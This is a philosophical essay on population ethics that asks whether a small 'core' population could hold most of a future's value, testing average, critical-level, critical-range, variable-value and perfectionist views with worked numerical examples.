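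A critical-level view uses that sum. Under this view, an added life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some fixed level, and by the amount of the excess. The average view approaches a critical-level view whose level is the average welfare of the background population. If counting animals puts that level close to zero, the result is close to the total view.

The average and total views also agree on how much better one outcome is than another. If 1,000 inaccessible civilisations each had as many lives as the settled future, all at the same average, the background would contain 10³³ lives. The core would move the average 10⁻¹⁹ of the way, and the settled future would move it about 10⁻³ of the way. The core's share would be 10⁻¹⁶, the same as on the total view.

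A far smaller background is enough for the average view to rank the two futures in the same order. Suppose that background lives have an average welfare of zero, each member of the core has a welfare of 100, and each settler has only 1. If no one else had ever lived, the core would be a hundred times better on the average view. By Tarsney and Thomas's formula, the settled future becomes better once the background exceeds about 10¹⁶ lives, and their lowest estimate of the number of mammals is 66 times that. With 10²⁷ background lives, the settled future would be better even if each settler had little more than a ten-trillionth of the welfare of someone in the core.

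This is very close to the Repugnant Conclusion, which the average view was supposed to avoid. Tarsney and Thomas call the general pattern Repugnant Addition. Given a suitable background population, adding a huge number of people with lives barely worth living can be better than adding a smaller number with excellent lives. When the background average is positive, the view can also imply that adding miserable people is better than adding a larger number of mildly happy ones. This is a version of the Sadistic Conclusion, which is also a problem for critical-level views.

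Similar results hold for many other views on which a life's contribution depends on who else exists. Views on which each extra person adds less value than the last, with a ceiling on the total that numbers can add, come to agree with a critical-level view. Several egalitarian views approach prioritarianism, which sums welfare after giving extra weight to the badly off. The background population must be large enough for the particular view, however, and Tarsney and Thomas can give no general threshold for views with diminishing value. One egalitarian view, which gives people sharply less weight the higher they rank in welfare, never comes to agree with any view that sums ordinary numbers.

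Tarsney and Thomas also calculate how much present welfare an average utilitarian should give up to make a catastrophe less likely. They imagine a present generation of 10¹⁰ people at a welfare of 1 and an even chance of losing a future of 10¹⁷ people at 2. With no background population, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a loss of about 0.02 in everyone's welfare today. With 10¹³ background lives averaging zero welfare, the same cut is worth about 2,000 times as much, and with 10²⁰ it is worth 10 million times as much. In the 10¹³ case, the importance of the future depends on the size of the background and hardly at all on the size of the future, so a fairly small core can do nearly as much good as a vast civilisation.

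The average view's verdict depends on the background population, so outsiders can manipulate it. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy, who can exchange messages but nothing else. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of simple animals with almost no welfare and send proof that they had done so. People in the Milky Way would then have to act almost as total utilitarians would. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this counts heavily against the view, since nearly everyone can be exploited somehow.

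### Norwegians and ancient Egyptians

Parfit rejects the average view because it could imply that it would be best if only Norwegians had children in future. If Norwegians were the best-off nation, everyone else's children would lower the average, even if those children had excellent lives and harmed nobody. In much the same way, the average view could favour limiting consciousness to a core chosen for its happiness.

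Whether the average view has this implication depends on how long the future lasts and who else is counted. Suppose that past humans had an average welfare of 50, that future Norwegians would have 100 and everyone else 90, and that populations stay at their present size. Over a billion years, a purely Norwegian future would bring the average to 99.9, while a future in which every nation has children would bring it to about 90. Over 1,000 years, the Norwegians alone would raise the average from 50 to only 50.02, while everyone together would raise it to about 66. If the average also includes 10²⁷ animals with an average welfare of zero, even a billion-year future would raise it about 1,300 times as much with every nation as with Norwegians alone. An average utilitarian can therefore avoid Parfit's conclusion by counting animals, but would also have to give up the case for a small core.

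One objection to the average view is that it makes the value of a new life depend on the background. Jeff McMahan first raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit gave it its standard form (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023, *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*). Whether a child with a good life makes the world better should not depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. By the same reasoning, whether the core makes the world better should not depend on how well Cretaceous fish lived.

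Grill tries to meet this objection with his own theory. He averages the lifetime welfare of people born in the same period, such as a year, and adds up the averages for all periods. The reference core and the settled future are then equally good if people live equally well in both, because they have the same average welfare for the same number of years. One birth a year would be enough, so if people lived for 100 years, the core would need only about 100 people, although so few might not have the rich and varied lives that Grill wants. Value is proportional to duration, so a core that lasted 1,000 years would have only a millionth of the value.

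Grill's theory favours a small core more than any other serious version of averaging, but it has a major fault. Tarsney and colleagues imagine three people with welfare levels of 11, 21 and 31. The person at 11 is born in the second period and the other two in the first, so the averages for the two periods are 11 and 26, which add up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone's welfare falls by 1, the averages become 30 for the first period and 15 for the second, which add up to 45. Under Grill's theory this is an improvement, although the same three people exist and each is worse off.

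Tarsney and colleagues add that being born at the same time does not make two lives relevant to each other. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child had no more reason than we do to consider how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and it would be odd to delay conception to avoid a year when many cicadas hatch. In a civilisation spread across galaxies, people moving at different speeds would also disagree about which births were simultaneous. These are good reasons to doubt the theory, and the case of the three people seems to me to refute it as it stands.

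### Uncertainty about how many minds there are

Nobody knows which animals are conscious, so an average utilitarian has to choose without knowing the size of the background population. The standard method is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. Tarsney argues that, when value is an average, this method gives far too much weight to possibilities in which very few conscious beings exist.

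His extreme case is solipsism, the hypothesis that only one mind exists. Ava, an average utilitarian, gives it a probability of one in a billion. Otherwise, she believes, there are 10¹⁸ conscious beings. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give 1,000 units each to 1,000 others. If other people exist, helping them raises the average by 10⁻¹², a million times as much as helping herself would. If solipsism is true, taking the unit raises the average by 1. Given the one-in-a-billion probability, that possibility adds 10⁻⁹ to the expected value of taking the unit, which makes it about a thousand times the expected value of helping others.

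Ignoring tiny probabilities would solve the problem in Ava's case, but Tarsney shows that it also arises with ordinary probabilities. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the universe will only ever contain 10²⁰ conscious beings and a 99% chance that it will contain 10⁵⁰. In expectation, a given gain in someone's welfare still matters about 10²⁸ times as much on the unlikely hypothesis as on the likely one.

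The core benefits from the same effect. Suppose there is a 99% probability that the background contains 10²⁷ lives and a 1% probability that only humans have ever been conscious, and that the core's people are equally far above the background average in both cases. The core's expected share of achievable value is then about 1%, compared with 10⁻¹³ without the second hypothesis. Almost all of that 1% comes from the case in which only humans have been conscious, so the core's expected share is roughly the probability that the background is small.

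One possible solution is to change how the average view is applied to risky choices. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has suggested dividing the expected total of welfare by the expected number of people, which would bring the core's score back down to about 10⁻¹³. But Tarsney shows that this rule can favour an option that is certain to turn out worse. Suppose there are two options, and the result of each depends on a fair coin. The first gives one person a welfare of 10 on heads, and nine people 20 each on tails. The second gives nine people 11 each on heads, and one person 21 on tails. The second option has the higher average however the coin lands, but under the rule it scores 12 and the first scores 19.

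The online essay *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* keeps the standard method but changes the probabilities. It uses the self-indication assumption, under which each of us should reason as if we were picked at random from all the people who might have existed. Given that we exist, a world then becomes more likely in proportion to the number of people in it. Ava's probability for solipsism falls from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻²⁷, and helping others is again a million times better. The number of people cancels out, so the reply works for a population of any size.

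Strangely, the assumption implies that if two physical theories fit the evidence equally well, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers, that theory is a trillion times as likely as the other before anyone does an experiment. Commenters on the essay also point out that accepting the assumption leads towards certainty that the number of people is infinite, in which case nothing we do could change the average. Anyone who gives even a small probability to a rival way of reasoning about their own existence still faces Tarsney's problem.

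The reply seems to help least with whether insects are conscious, which is the uncertainty that matters most for the core. The same number of humans have lived, with the same evidence about insects, whether or not insects are conscious. The self-indication assumption therefore gives someone who already knows they are human no reason to think that insects feel anything, and the 1% chance of a small background does not change.

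## Critical-level views and the threshold for a life that adds value

With a large enough background population, the average view behaves like a critical-level view whose level depends on how well other creatures have lived. Some economists and philosophers hold a critical-level view with a level that stays the same whoever else exists. They value an outcome by adding up *w* − *c* for every person, where *w* is the person's lifetime welfare and *c* is the critical level. A life below *c* therefore makes the world worse, even if the person is glad to be alive.

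If *c* is zero, this is the total view. A positive *c* avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because adding lives barely worth living then makes an outcome worse.

### The case for a critical level

Blackorby and Donaldson introduced the view in *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (1984). In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) argues that some critical level must exist. Suppose we could add one person, at any level of welfare, without affecting anyone else. Adding them can't be an improvement if their life is miserable enough, and it is hard to believe that it would make things worse no matter how happy they were. So if we can compare any two outcomes, there must be a level at which the world is equally good with or without this person. There can be only one such level. If adding the person at level 5 and adding them at level 15 were each as good as adding nobody,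 the two would be equally good. But a life at 15 is better for that person and no worse for anyone else.

This argument allows the critical level to vary. On the average view, for example, the level is the average welfare of everyone else. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, argue for a constant level, using the principle that the welfare of people already dead should not affect how we rank outcomes. A constant level therefore avoids the objection that the value of adding a person today should not depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were.

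A positive critical level also favours long lives over short ones. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that it makes one life with welfare of 10 better than two proportionally shorter lives with welfare of 5 each. With a critical level of 3, the single life is worth 7 and the two shorter lives are worth 4 in total.

In 1996 Broome rejected the view because two of its implications seemed wrong to him. If *c* is below the level of a very good life, it can be worth some sacrifice by existing people to create another person. If *c* is above the level of a modestly good life, it can be worth a sacrifice to prevent someone from having one. By 2004 he had changed his mind. *The Standardized Total Principle* (2004), a chapter of his book *Weighing Lives*, describes a critical-level view as total utilitarianism in the only form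 that makes good sense. Cullity (2005), reviewing the book, explains that Broome separates two ideas in the phrase "barely worth living". A life may be worth continuing for the person who already has it without being worth adding to the world, and this might be true of Parfit's drab lives.

### Where this leaves the core

Suppose that *c* is 10 and that each member of the core has a lifetime welfare of 100. Each life adds 90, so the reference core's 10¹⁴ lives are worth 9 × 10¹⁵. A settled future of 10³⁰ people at 11 each is worth 10³⁰, about a hundred trillion times as much. If the settlers have 9 each instead, their future is worth −10³⁰. That is worse than an empty world, which is worth 0, and even worse than a core whose members live in misery at −100, which would be worth −1.1 × 10¹⁶.

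The settled future overtakes the core once its people average just 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ above the critical level, so in practice the comparison depends only on whether the settlers' average welfare is above or below *c*. A minority of excellent lives can raise the average enough. If one settler in ten has a welfare of 100 and the rest have 1, the average is 10.9 and the settled future is easily better.

If the settlers live as well as the core's members do, each of them also adds 90, and the core's share of the settled future's value is 10⁻¹⁶, as on the total view. So a critical level does not favour small populations as such. With welfare per head fixed, enlarging the core makes the outcome better if its members are above the level and worse if they are below it, in which case having no core is best. A small core could be better than both a large one and none only if limited resources force a choice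 between more minds and better lives.

Anyone who defends the core on these grounds therefore has to expect most lives in any larger future to be below *c*. As Bostrom argued, the settlers are unlikely to be poor, but their lives could be short.

### Very short lives

In the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a future populated mainly by digital beings that exist to perform one task and then shut down. They note that such a future might have negative value on a critical-level view, even if the beings were happy. Mogensen applies the same point to Robin Hanson's scenario in which brain emulations do most of the economy's work by making copies of themselves, called "spurs", that last for minutes or hours. Mogensen thinks a spur would probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because it has so little time to accumulate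 welfare.

A member of the core who gains 100 units of welfare over 100 years gains about 0.0001 in an hour, so a spur that is just as happy for its single hour contributes almost −10. If we divided the hours of one 100-year life among separate spurs, we would have 876,600 lives with the same total welfare of 100 but a combined value of about −8.8 million, compared with 90 for the single life. A being this happy has to experience ten years of life before its existence makes the world better.

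This result depends on subtracting *c* once per life. If the view instead subtracted 0.1 for each year of experience, a century of happy experience would be worth 90 whether one person had it all or it was split among 876,600 spurs, and the short-lived population would no longer be a disaster.

But a yearly level has a serious problem. If someone who gains only 0.05 units a year lives to 100 instead of 50, they gain another 2.5 units, yet on the yearly version the extra years make the world worse by 2.5. The yearly version therefore implies that this person's early death would improve the world, even though they would lose by it and nobody else would benefit. If *c* applies once per life, the extra years improve the world by 2.5, as they should. The yearly version also gives up the preference for long lives, which was one of the reasons for having a critical level.

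Mogensen discusses another option, proposed by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, which is to set a lower critical level for species with less integrated lives, falling to zero for creatures that live only in the present. He objects that this brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, because enough ants with lives barely worth living would then be better than any large population of flourishing humans. Likewise, with a critical level of zero, 10³⁰ happy spurs living for an hour each would be worth about 10²⁶, ten billion times as much as the core.

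We could also count a spur as an episode in the life of the emulation that made it, and then it would not need 10 units of its own. Mogensen grants that personal identity is blurred in this scenario but finds it plausible that spurs are separate individuals.

If the same level applies to animals, the core may matter much less than the wildlife around it. By Tarsney and Thomas's cautious figures, about 10¹⁰ wild mammals are born each year, or 10¹⁹ over a billion years. If their welfare is close to zero, each contributes about −10, for a total of −10²⁰, a loss about 11,000 times as large as the core's value. These animals would also exist if humans died out, so they do not lower the core's score. But machines that left no room for wildlife would then do far more good than the core's members do by living. Mogensen similarly concludes that humanity's present tendency to wipe out animals would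 no longer count for much against it.

### A range instead of a level

Many people think that adding a person is neither good nor bad across a wide range of fairly good lives. *Should We Value Population?* (Broome 2005) explains that these additions can't all leave the world exactly as good as before because, as in Broome's earlier argument, two different levels of wellbeing can't both be equal to adding nobody. Critical-range views therefore treat adding such a person and adding nobody as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

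Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, sets out the rule for comparing two outcomes by their values at every critical level in the range. One outcome is at least as good as the other only if its value is at least as great at every level. If each outcome has the greater value at some levels, the two are incomparable.

With critical levels from 5 to 20, the reference core is worth between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 9.5 × 10¹⁵. The settled future's value depends on how well its people live.

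| Welfare of each settler | Value if *c* is 10 | Value across the range from 5 to 20 | Settled future compared with the core, using the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6 × 10³⁰ | −1.6 × 10³¹ to −10³⁰ | Worse |
| 9 | −10³⁰ | −1.1 × 10³¹ to 4 × 10³⁰ | Incomparable |
| 11 | 10³⁰ | −9 × 10³⁰ to 6 × 10³⁰ | Incomparable |
| 21 | 1.1 × 10³¹ | 10³⁰ to 1.6 × 10³¹ | Better |
| 100 | 9 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10³¹ to 9.5 × 10³¹ | Better |

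The range removes the sudden reversal at 10, but the core is better only if the settlers' welfare is below 5. If the settlers live as well as the core's members, the core's share of the value is still 10⁻¹⁶ at every level in the range.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, explains two outcomes as incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one. On his account, one person could reasonably prefer the core to a settled future at 11, and another could reasonably prefer the reverse.

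Broome's main objection is that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". Harming someone while also making a neutral change should be bad overall, but on a critical-range view it may not be. Suppose the settlers at 11 can exist only if the core's members fall from 100 to −100. At a critical level of 5, the combined outcome is worth about 6 × 10³⁰, far more than the happy core alone, and at a level of 20 it is worth far less. The two outcomes are therefore incomparable, so adding the settlers and ruining the life of everyone in the core is not worse than leaving the core happy. Broome raises the same objection about climate change, which will kill a great many people and also alter how many are ever born. If the change in population is neutral in this greedy way, it could cancel the badness of all those deaths, which he considers absurd.

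Rabinowicz replies that greediness is an acceptable feature of neutrality. This is easier to believe when a choice adds a few people than when it adds 10¹⁶ for each existing person, because in the second case almost nothing that happened to the core could affect the comparison.

Broome prefers to say that there is a single, vague critical level. *Cost‐benefit analysis and population* (2000) says that adding a person may be neither determinately good nor determinately bad over a wide range of welfare. Cullity notes that this leads to the same greedy results, because Broome has to compare outcomes at every level in the vague zone. Broome compromises on a zone wide enough to soften the Repugnant Conclusion but narrow enough to keep the greediness tolerable.

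### The Sadistic Conclusion

With a critical level of 10, adding one person at −100 lowers the value of the world by 110, while adding 111 people at 9 lowers it by 111. Adding the one miserable person is therefore better than adding the 111 people with lives worth living. Arrhenius (2000) calls this the Sadistic Conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. He also derives a stronger version, in which any population of bad lives is better than some population made up entirely of good ones. At the scale of the worked example, a settled future of 10³⁰ people at 9 is worse than one containing 9 × 10²⁷ people at −100.

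Arrhenius finds another odd result among lives below the critical level. If the level is 10, ten people at welfare 5 are worth −50 and thirty people at 8 are worth −60. The smaller group therefore counts as better, although everyone in the larger group is better off and it has more welfare both in total and on average. A critical-level view does favour a small population here, but for a reason few supporters of a core would want to use.

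He does not think critical-level views are alone in having such problems. His theorem starts from three modest conditions:

1. If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
2. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
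3. For some number of people, adding that many very happy lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding the same number of lives barely worth living.

Arrhenius proves that any theory that ranks all populations by welfare alone and meets these conditions has at least one of three unwelcome implications: the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* proves that, for a wide class of theories, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion leads to the Sadistic one. The Sadistic Conclusion is still a strong objection to a positive critical level, but people who reject the total view as repugnant should expect to accept something comparably unattractive.

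One response is to set *c* very low, so that only rather poor lives count against the world. Bykvist (2007) replies that this makes the Sadistic Conclusion less shocking but the Repugnant Conclusion more troublesome. Another response is to use a range that starts at zero. With a range from 5 to 20, a life at 4 is worth living but still makes the world worse, so the Sadistic Conclusion remains. With a range from 0 to 20, adding such a life is neutral and the Sadistic Conclusion disappears, but a settled future at 4 is incomparable with the core instead of worse. Arrhenius accepts that his proof fails if some populations are incomparable, but he doubts that a theory concerned only with welfare can explain why a very happy population and a barely happy one should be incomparable.

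Thornley also objects to both single-level and range views. With a single level at 10, one life at 10.01 is better than any number of lives at 9.99, even if the two levels differ only by the pain of a hangnail. A range avoids this but makes greediness worse. Under a range, a blissful core plus enough people whose lives contain some happiness and no suffering need not be better than a core in agony.

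In his own proposal, which has no critical level, incomparability arises because happiness and suffering have no exact exchange rate. In his simplest version, the weight *r* on happiness can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and a life is worth *r* times its happiness minus (1 − *r*) times its suffering. One population is at least as good as another only if it has at least as much value at every permitted weight. A life with 11 units of happiness and 10 of suffering is worth 2.6 when *r* is 0.6 and −1.6 when *r* is 0.4, so adding it is neither good nor bad. Adding a life with some happiness and no suffering always makes the world better, and the proposal avoids the Sadistic Conclusion.

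This reverses the verdict on short-lived digital beings. A spur that is mildly content for an hour and never suffers adds value, and 10³⁰ of them would outweigh the core. A settled future whose people had much deeper joys but nearly as much suffering might be incomparable with the core rather than better. Thornley's view is more plausible than a fixed critical level, but it protects the core much less, since enough of Parfit's painless lives of muzak and potatoes would again be better than the core.

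## Views on which a small number is enough

A critical-level view favours a small population only when the larger alternative consists mostly of poor lives. Some other views favour a small core even when everyone in the larger future would live just as well. On these views, adding people to a large enough population does almost no good.

### Lives that count for less and less

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the idea that extra people matter more when there are few people than when there are many. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, describes Hurka's supporting analogy: people go to great trouble to save the last few members of an endangered species simply because so few are left. Philosophers call views like Hurka's variable-value views. These views treat small populations much as the total view does, and large ones much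 as the average view does.

A simple version multiplies average lifetime welfare by a factor that rises towards 1 as the number of lives grows:

value = average welfare × (1 − e^(−*N*/*K*)).

Here *N* is the number of lives, e is about 2.718, and *K* is a constant that sets how many lives are enough. When *N* is far below *K*, doubling the population nearly doubles the value. The factor reaches 0.63 when *N* equals *K* and 0.9 when *N* is 2.3 times *K*, after which it hardly increases.

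Suppose *K* is 10¹⁰, slightly more than the number of people now alive, and count only future lives. Reaching 90% of the ceiling then takes 2.3 × 10¹⁰ lives, which the reference core, with 100,000 births a year, produces in 230,000 years. Over a billion years, the core and the settled future both come so close to the ceiling that they differ in value only if their average welfare differs. If average welfare is 100 in the core and 60 among the settlers, the core is worth 100 and the settled future 60. If everyone lives equally well, the core scores almost exactly 1.

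| *K* | Lives needed for 90% of the ceiling | People alive at any time, if spread over a billion years | Reference core's score at equal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 2,300 | almost 1 |
| 10¹² | 2.3 × 10¹² | 230,000 | almost 1 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 23 million | 0.63 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 230 billion | 0.0001 |
| 10²² | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |

In the first row, the core could be smaller than the typical minimum viable population of about 4,000, so biology, not ethics, would set its minimum size. The core soon becomes inadequate further down the table. A core at 100 is better than a settled future at 60 only if *K* is below about 1.1 × 10¹⁴.

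The economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber proposed a rank-discounted view in 2014 that has a similar ceiling. As Spears and Stefánsson present it in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (2024), the view ranks everyone who ever lives from worst-off to best-off, multiplies the welfare of the person in position *r* by βʳ, where β is slightly less than 1, and adds up the results. Each person's welfare gets slightly less weight than that of the person before, and the sum of the weights stays below a fixed limit however many people there are. When everyone has equal welfare, setting β at 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ gives the same curve as setting *K* at 10¹⁰.

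Inequality makes a large difference, because the 2.3 × 10¹⁰ worst-off people receive 90% of the weight. If one in 10¹⁹ settlers has a welfare of 50 and the rest have 100, the 10¹¹ people at 50 receive nearly all the weight. The settled future is then worth only about half as much as a core in which everyone has 100. The core would lose just as much if one in a thousand of its members had 50.

Both views can count adding a happy person as a loss, so when populations are large enough they reject the step from A to A+ in Huemer's argument for the total view. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng showed in 1989 that a view which never counts such an addition as a loss can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by sometimes ranking an unequal population above an equal one of the same size that has more total welfare. Sider constructs such a theory, which he calls "geometrism". He lines up the happy people from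 the best-off downwards and divides each person's welfare by successive powers of a number *r* slightly greater than 1. He does the same for people with negative welfare, starting with the most miserable. Adding a happy life then always improves the world, but the total for happy lives still has a ceiling. However, the theory gives more weight to the welfare of happy people who are better off. If *r* is 2, to take an extreme case, two people at 100 and 50 are worth 125, but two people at 75 each are worth 112.5. Sider uses the theory to show that a compromise between the total and average views need not count a happy addition as a loss, but he does not recommend it.

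### How many lives are enough

The core's score depends heavily on *K*, so a defender needs to justify the value they choose. The endangered-species analogy suggests a very low *K*, since few conservationists want a safe population of several thousand to grow a hundredfold. But conservationists aim to keep the species in existence, and that aim gives no reason to think that the ten-thousandth animal's life matters less than the tenth's.

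A better reason might be that new kinds of experience run out. When the world has little music, almost any new piece adds something. Once composers have written nearly every kind that listeners can tell apart, another piece adds less, and it makes sense to want better music instead of more.

The formula above follows from this idea if there are *K* kinds of good life and each new person has one of them at random. After *N* lives, the share of kinds lived at least once is, on average, very close to 1 − e^(−*N*/*K*). A core that planned for variety would do better than chance and could cover 90% of 10 billion kinds with 9 billion lives, but a core of near-identical emulations would cover hardly any.

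However, the number of kinds depends on how finely we divide them. If lives can differ in 33 yes-or-no ways that matter, there are about 10¹⁰ kinds. With 100 such ways, there are about 10³⁰, and the core's score falls from almost 1 to about 10⁻¹⁶. It is also unclear whether repetition makes a life less valuable. A person whose life resembles an earlier one enjoys it just as much, and few people think that torture matters less because someone else has already suffered the same way.

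The philosopher Larry Temkin gives a more general reason for ceilings, which Beckstead (2013) explains in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Gymnastics judges give a mark out of ten for each event and add up the marks, so even a perfect score on the bars can make up for only so much on the beam. The number of good lives might similarly be one ideal among several, each with a maximum score. This explains why there could be a ceiling but not how high it would be, and Temkin himself rejects such a limit on the value of future generations.

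Spears and Stefánsson try to set the constant by asking about a single life. If the future is enormous and most people in it live much better than anyone does now, would history as a whole have been worse for containing one more happy professor from the 2020s, whose existence affected nobody else? They expect most readers to say no. Because the professor is worse off than average, adding this person to the variable-value formula slightly lowers average welfare and slightly raises the other factor. For the answer to be no, the gain must be at least as large as the loss.

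In a settled future of 10³⁰ people, if the professor is half as well off as the average settler, *K* must be at least 8 × 10²⁹. The core's score is then less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, almost as low as on the total view. The rank-discounted view gives a similar result, with the equivalent of *K* at about 1.4 × 10³⁰ or more. Spears and Stefánsson use a method adapted from the economist Matthew Rabin to show how a judgement about something small has drastic consequences at a larger scale. Rabin showed that if people who choose gambles by expected utility always refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum at all.

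A defender of a low *K* can insist that the professor does make history worse, as the average view also implies, but that is hard to believe of one happy and harmless life. The argument does not affect geometrism, because geometrism always counts such a life as an improvement. Its defenders have to justify its preference for inequality instead.

### The best things in life

Parfit suggested resisting the Repugnant Conclusion with a view he calls perfectionism, according to which losing one of the best things in life makes the world worse even if people gain a large net benefit in exchange. He counts the best creative work, aesthetic experience and relationships among these things. He imagines a series of changes that lead from a population with excellent lives to a far larger one with only muzak and potatoes. The first change removes Mozart's music, the second removes Haydn's, and later ones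 destroy Venice and then Verona.

According to perfectionism, no number of settlers with drab lives could make up for losing a core that still had the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. The settlers in the main comparison live as well as the core's members do, so they have these things too. Perfectionism therefore gives a reason to prefer the core to them only if extra people who enjoy the best things add no value.

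A small population might miss some of the best things. If a composer greater than Mozart were born once in every 10²⁰ lives, the settled future would have about ten billion such composers, while the core would have a one in a million chance of having even one. Unconscious machines might write equally good music, but they could not take part in the best friendships in the way conscious beings can.

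Parfit raised two doubts of his own. First, he rejects any view that ranks preventing great suffering wholly below preserving the best things, but he sets this problem aside because nobody in his imagined populations suffers greatly. Second, there may be no sharp line between the best things and the rest. Cardinal Newman held that no amount of pain could be as bad as the smallest sin, and pain and sin are at least very different things. Haydn, by contrast, is nearly as good as Mozart, someone else is nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. If enough of each can make up for losing the one above, enough muzak can make up for losing Mozart. A perfectionist therefore has to say that, at some step, no amount of the lesser music can make up for losing the better, although the two are almost equally good.

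Parfit wrote that the view sometimes seemed to him "crazy", but he could see no other way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. According to Beard and Kaczmarek's *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, he later adopted what he called the Simple View, on which every life worth living is good in itself and its value doesn't diminish as others are added. He still hoped to deny that enough modest lives must outweigh a smaller number of much better ones. If he could, a drab future wouldn't have to outweigh the core, but 10³⁰ lives as excellent as those in the core still would, because the Simple View puts no upper limit on their combined value.

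### Survival for its own sake

A core might also matter because it keeps humanity in existence. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that more happy people would get to live. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as a natural wonder or a great work of art might be. The second reason requires only that humanity continue, so a few thousand people might be enough.

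This is a good reason to prefer a core to extinction, but it does not show that the core has most of the value a future could have. Suppose we add a fixed value for humanity's survival to the sum of everyone's welfare. Humanity survives in the settled future too, so the core scores 0.5 only if survival alone is worth as much as the welfare of all 10³⁰ settlers. Someone who cared only about survival could give the core a full score, but would have to give the same score to a core whose members were miserable.

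It is also unclear what has to survive. The essay *‘Humanity’* notes that Frick raises this question at the end of his paper without settling it, and that people often talk about humanity as if it were a corporate body distinct from its members. If that is right, a few thousand people kept fed and amused by machines might not be enough, because humanity's institutions and projects might have ended. A community of emulations that carried them on might have a better claim to be humanity's continuation.

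### What the later generations are worth

Beckstead tests the idea of a ceiling with two cases. In the first, civilisation has lasted for a billion years and the Sun is about to make the Earth uninhabitable, but people have a chance to settle another planet for a billion more years. In the second, people have flourished across much of the galaxy for 100 trillion years when they get the same chance. Settling the planet seems much more important in the first case, which a ceiling would explain.

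Beckstead suspects that this reaction is a mistake about proportions. In one experiment, people preferred a programme that would save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to one that would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. Similarly, the extra billion years would double the length of civilisation in the first case and add only a hundred-thousandth in the second, although the same number of people would live on the new planet in both. He admits that more experiments would be needed to show that people are making the same error here.

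His next case is harder for a defender of ceilings. After 100 trillion years, people discover that they could flourish for another 10⁸⁰ years. If they are already close to the ceiling, those extra years add almost no value. If *K* is 10¹⁰, the core gets close to the ceiling very early. It has had 10¹¹ lives after its first million years, and if everyone then died painlessly, losing the other 999 million years would reduce its total value by only about one part in 22,000.

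We could let the ceiling rise with the number of possible lives. The extra 10⁸⁰ years would then matter again, but the core would get a tiny score because so many more lives had been possible. Beckstead also objects that two identical histories would differ in value just because the people in one of them had passed up a better option.

Risk makes the problem worse. It is hard to believe that misery matters less because many happy people have already lived, so suppose we discount happiness but give misery its full weight. Beckstead imagines that the next period has a 90% chance of going well, with a value of 100, and a 10% chance of going badly, with a value of −100. If happiness now counts for only 5% of its original weight, the good outcome adds 4.5 to the expected value and the bad one subtracts 10, so a period with a value of zero would be better. In a core that is already a million years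 old, happiness has only 1/22,000 of its original weight. Even a one in 10,000 chance that the next generation would be as miserable as it was expected to be happy would then be enough reason to let the population die out.

Applying a separate ceiling to each generation would prevent later generations from becoming almost worthless, and would suit a core that stays small but lasts a very long time. Beard and Kaczmarek explain why Parfit rejected this approach, using the case of an enormous population in which one person in ten billion has a miserable life. If everyone lives in the same century, the ceiling limits the value of the good lives but not the badness of the miserable ones, so the outcome is very bad. If the same people are spread over ten billion centuries, the outcome is very good. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion, because the same people have the same lives in both cases.

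### Lives long ago and far away

The figures so far count only future lives. If *K* is 10¹⁰ and past lives count too, the 117 billion humans who have already lived provide all but about one part in 100,000 of the value that numbers can add. Only average welfare can then improve much, so the view becomes the average view in practice and has the same problems with ancient Egyptians, fish and aliens.

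Beckstead imagines world leaders who decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. They then learn that a large and very happy civilisation, now out of reach, planted life on Earth long ago. If past lives count towards a ceiling, the leaders should conclude that stopping asteroids is much less important than they had thought. The same would follow if they learned that the universe is infinite and contains many flourishing societies. Few people would accept either conclusion. Beckstead adds that in a large universe the good we can do for others would shrink while our own interests mattered to us as much as ever, so on some moral theories we could neglect the poor because distant strangers were happy.

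In the Forethought essay *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a small population would not be enough even if the value of the whole universe had a ceiling. The universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and over so small a change, value rises almost in proportion to the number of good lives added. Suppose that the value of the universe is *T*/(*T* + *K*), where *T* is the number of good lives anywhere and *K* is a constant, and that 10³³ people live elsewhere. Adding the settled future then raises the value almost 10¹⁶ times as much as adding the core does, which is close to the ratio on the total view. Tarsney and Thomas found a similar result for the average view.

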